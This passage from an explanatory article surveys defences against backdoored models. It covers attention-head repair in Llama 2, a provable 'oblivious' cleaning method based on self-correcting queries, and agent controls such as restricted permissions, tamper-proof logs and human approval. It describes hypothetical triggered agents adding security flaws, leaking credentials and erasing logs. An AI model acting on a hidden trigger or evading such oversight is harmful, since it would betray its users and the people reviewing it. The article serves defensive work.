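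Even 0.52 overstates how well the method worked, because the average includes clean models. These have no backdoor to remove, so the programme set their first factor to 1. The published averages imply that about three-sevenths of the models were clean, so a team that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43.

Stronger treatment mostly damaged the models. One entry reduced attack success to 40.5%, the lowest of any entry, but its average exam score fell to 25%, the same as guessing. Its fidelity was 0.30, well below the score for leaving the models untreated.

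Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is "an unsolved scientific problem". The methods in their programme can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

More recent work tries to identify which parts of a language model respond to the trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines attention heads, the parallel units that determine how much the model uses each piece of text when processing the others. Heads normally attend to different parts of the text, but when a trigger appears, many concentrate on it and their attention patterns become very similar.

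Jin and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 and measured how similar the patterns of two attention heads were, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The 99th percentile of similarity was between 0.89 and 0.93 on clean text and between 0.97 and 0.995 on triggered text.

The repair starts by giving each head a safety score. A head scores badly if its pattern closely matches another head's and it strongly influences the model's error. Requiring both protects heads that are similar for harmless reasons. Training then pulls the suspicious heads towards the average pattern of the safe ones. A short round of retraining on clean examples restores ordinary performance. This retraining changes the suspicious heads less than the others so that the backdoor doesn't return.

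Jin and colleagues report that their method significantly reduced attack success while preserving the models' performance on their tasks. They tested it on sentiment classification, news classification and written answers, in models with up to about 7 billion weights. Unlike several earlier methods, it doesn't need a clean copy of the model. A recipient who had a trusted clean copy could often just run that instead.

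The main limitation is that the repair begins only after a triggered input arrives. Jin and colleagues propose monitoring the attention heads during use and starting the repair when they become unusually similar. That could work for a company that processes documents in batches and can hold back the results. An agent that acts immediately would also have to be stopped when the heads become unusually similar, or the first triggered input could cause harm before the repair starts.

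### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

All these methods rely on signs that a backdoor may not leave, and none guarantees success. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them and does no harm if there are none.

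The technique comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, meaning it keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. Someone who wants 17 + 25 can avoid asking for it directly by choosing a random number, say 60, and asking for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. They then ask for 77 + 65 and get 42, the correct answer.

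The probability that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error soon becomes tiny, and the user never has to find out which questions the program gets wrong.

A backdoored model works well on most inputs and badly on a few that the attacker chose. If the correct output for one input can be computed from the correct outputs for several random inputs, a defender can query the model on the random inputs instead and avoid showing it the trigger.

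#### Straight lines and curves

The simplest case is a model that predicts a number whose true relationship to the input is close to linear. Suppose the correct rule is y = 3x + 2, but the attacker has made the model answer 500 at x = 1. The defender queries the model at x = 4 and x = 6 and receives 14 and 20. The line through those points gives 5 at x = 1, which is correct. Repeating this with other pairs of points and taking the median of the results protects against the occasional bad answer.

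When the input has many variables, the defender chooses random points on a straight line through the input of interest. Each point must individually look like a typical input, because the attacker could have planted wrong outputs at atypical ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such points exist for inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of variables, and the defender needs no labelled data.

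The disadvantage is that the method amplifies small errors in the model. Guaranteeing an answer within δ of the correct rule for n variables requires a model that is within δ/(20n) of that rule on most inputs. With 1,000 variables, the model's error must be 20,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the defender's answer. Another version of the method amplifies errors less, provided the noise in the true data is harmless.

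The method also works when the true relationship is a polynomial of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line. Errors can then grow by a factor of around (80nd²)^d. For n = 1,000 variables and d = 2, that is about 10^11, so the guarantee is of little use unless the model is almost perfect on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for a closely related goal, errors must grow very rapidly in this way under any method.

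#### Yes-or-no decisions

Another result produces an entire clean model instead of one answer at a time. It applies to functions of n inputs that are each 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S · Π_{i∈S} x_i

where S runs over all groups of inputs and c_S is the weight of each group's product. Consider a rule that returns x₁ when x₃ is 1 and x₂ when x₃ is −1. It can be written as

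½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₂x₃

All four weights have size ½, and all other products have weight 0. Goldwasser and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least τ, so this function is ½-heavy.

A rare backdoor can barely change these weights. If it reverses the answer on a fraction ε of inputs, each weight moves by at most 2ε. With a backdoor on one input in a thousand, the four large weights stay above 0.49 in absolute value and all the others stay below 0.003. The defender can therefore query the suspect model to learn which products matter, whatever rare backdoor the attacker planted. They then discard the model's own weights and estimate new ones from trusted labelled examples.

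This covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For trees whose depth is about log₂ n, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a suspect model can be cleaned efficiently, while researchers conjecture that no efficient method can learn all such trees from random examples alone. This difference matters because a defender who can easily train a new model doesn't need to clean an old one.

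#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for yes-or-no functions compares the cleaned model with a benign source of models, defined without any reference to the suspect. It could be whatever honest training would have produced. Write G for the distribution of cleaned models and G_ideal for the benign one. The requirement is

TV(G, G_ideal) ≤ a negligible amount

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the guessing game described earlier, this is the best advantage that any inspector could achieve, even with unlimited computing time. The attacker therefore has almost no influence over which model comes out. For the methods that predict numbers, the guarantee is weaker, and the attacker may still be able to shift an answer within the allowed error.

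The defender doesn't have to assume anything about how the suspect model works. The model's average accuracy must be high, but the defender can check that with a modest random sample of labelled examples. The methods use only the model's answers, so they would work on an obfuscated network whose weights nobody could interpret. They don't guarantee that every answer is correct, since an honestly trained model makes mistakes too.

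The theorems mainly assume that the true labels are close to a linear, polynomial or τ-heavy function and that the inputs follow a known distribution, in this case the uniform one. Photographs and sentences are nothing like uniform random inputs, and nobody has shown how to recover the label of a stop sign from the labels of unrelated random photographs. For trees of depth log₂ n, the suspect model's error rate must also be at most about 1/n², ignoring a constant factor, which is around one mistake in a million for 1,000 input variables.

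Randomized smoothing, an existing defence, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the outputs. It can fail against a backdoor because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an attacker can corrupt the outputs for every input close to the original without noticeably lowering average accuracy. Their own method avoids this by testing the model on inputs drawn from across the whole input range.

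They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real systems. It is still unknown whether common kinds of real data have a suitable structure and whether reading the weights would help. For now, a recipient can't apply the guarantee to a downloaded image classifier or language model.

### Limiting what the model can do

When cleaning can't guarantee safety, the recipient can limit the harm that a backdoor could cause. This is easiest with agents, because an agent's model only writes text, and a separate program picks out an action from that text and carries it out. Restrictions in that program or on the computer it runs on still apply however well the backdoor is hidden. Zeng and colleagues recommend limiting the agent's permissions, recording what it does and requiring a person's approval for consequential actions.

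#### Permissions

Zeng and colleagues warn that two popular agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, give the model access to a command line, the network and login details by default. A triggered backdoor could then give an attacker roughly the same access as the user.

An agent that can't reach the internet can't download a harmful program or send files to an attacker, and no agent can leak passwords it doesn't have. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise keeping login details, sensitive files and live business systems out of an agent's reach unless the task requires them.

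Restricting a model's permissions doesn't prevent it from misusing the access it still has. A coding agent has to be able to change code, so a backdoor could still make it add a security flaw. If someone later runs that code on a system with broader access, the flaw can cause damage beyond what the agent's own permissions allow.

#### Records

Someone reading a log of commands, file changes and network connections can notice misbehaviour, work out what the agent affected and end the session before more harm follows. The log doesn't stop anything by itself, so the sooner someone reads it, the more harm they can prevent.

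The log can also help with later repairs. The text logged just before a harmful command may contain the trigger, which most recipients otherwise have no way to obtain. The log should include command results and file contents as well as the user's requests, because Zeng and colleagues showed that the trigger can be in either. For example, it could be the name of a server that appears halfway through a task. The log should also be kept where the agent can't change it, since a program running with the agent's permissions could otherwise erase it.

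A recipient who knows the trigger can block it. Blocking works best against a single fixed phrase, and Kaneko notes that it fails against an attacker who can generate new triggers. The safer response to a confirmed backdoor is to stop using the checkpoint.

#### Human approval

Zeng and colleagues recommend requiring a reviewer's approval before the agent runs commands it has written, changes files or sends data outside the organisation. Approval is the only one of the three measures that can block a harmful action the agent has permission to take, but it works only if the reviewer recognises the action as harmful.

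A short command that downloads and runs a program may look like routine software installation, and the reviewer sees the address but not what the program does. Even a careful reviewer who catches 90% of harmful commands has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of missing at least one if the trigger appears on five separate occasions. People who approve hundreds of harmless commands a day may well catch fewer. Fixed rules can replace some of this review, for instance by blocking any command that runs a newly downloaded program.

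#### Models that only give answers

These controls are less useful for a model that takes no actions. If a backdoored classifier approves a fraudulent loan, the harm comes from its ordinary output, so limiting its access to files would not prevent it.

The recipient can compare the model's outputs with those of a second model from an unrelated source and send any input on which the two disagree to a person. Reese and colleagues note that different backdoored models don't share the same triggers and behaviours, so a trigger for one should rarely work on the other. But models without backdoors also disagree. Two classifiers that are each 94% accurate could disagree on up to 12% of ordinary inputs, leaving someone to review as many as 1,200 in every 10,000.
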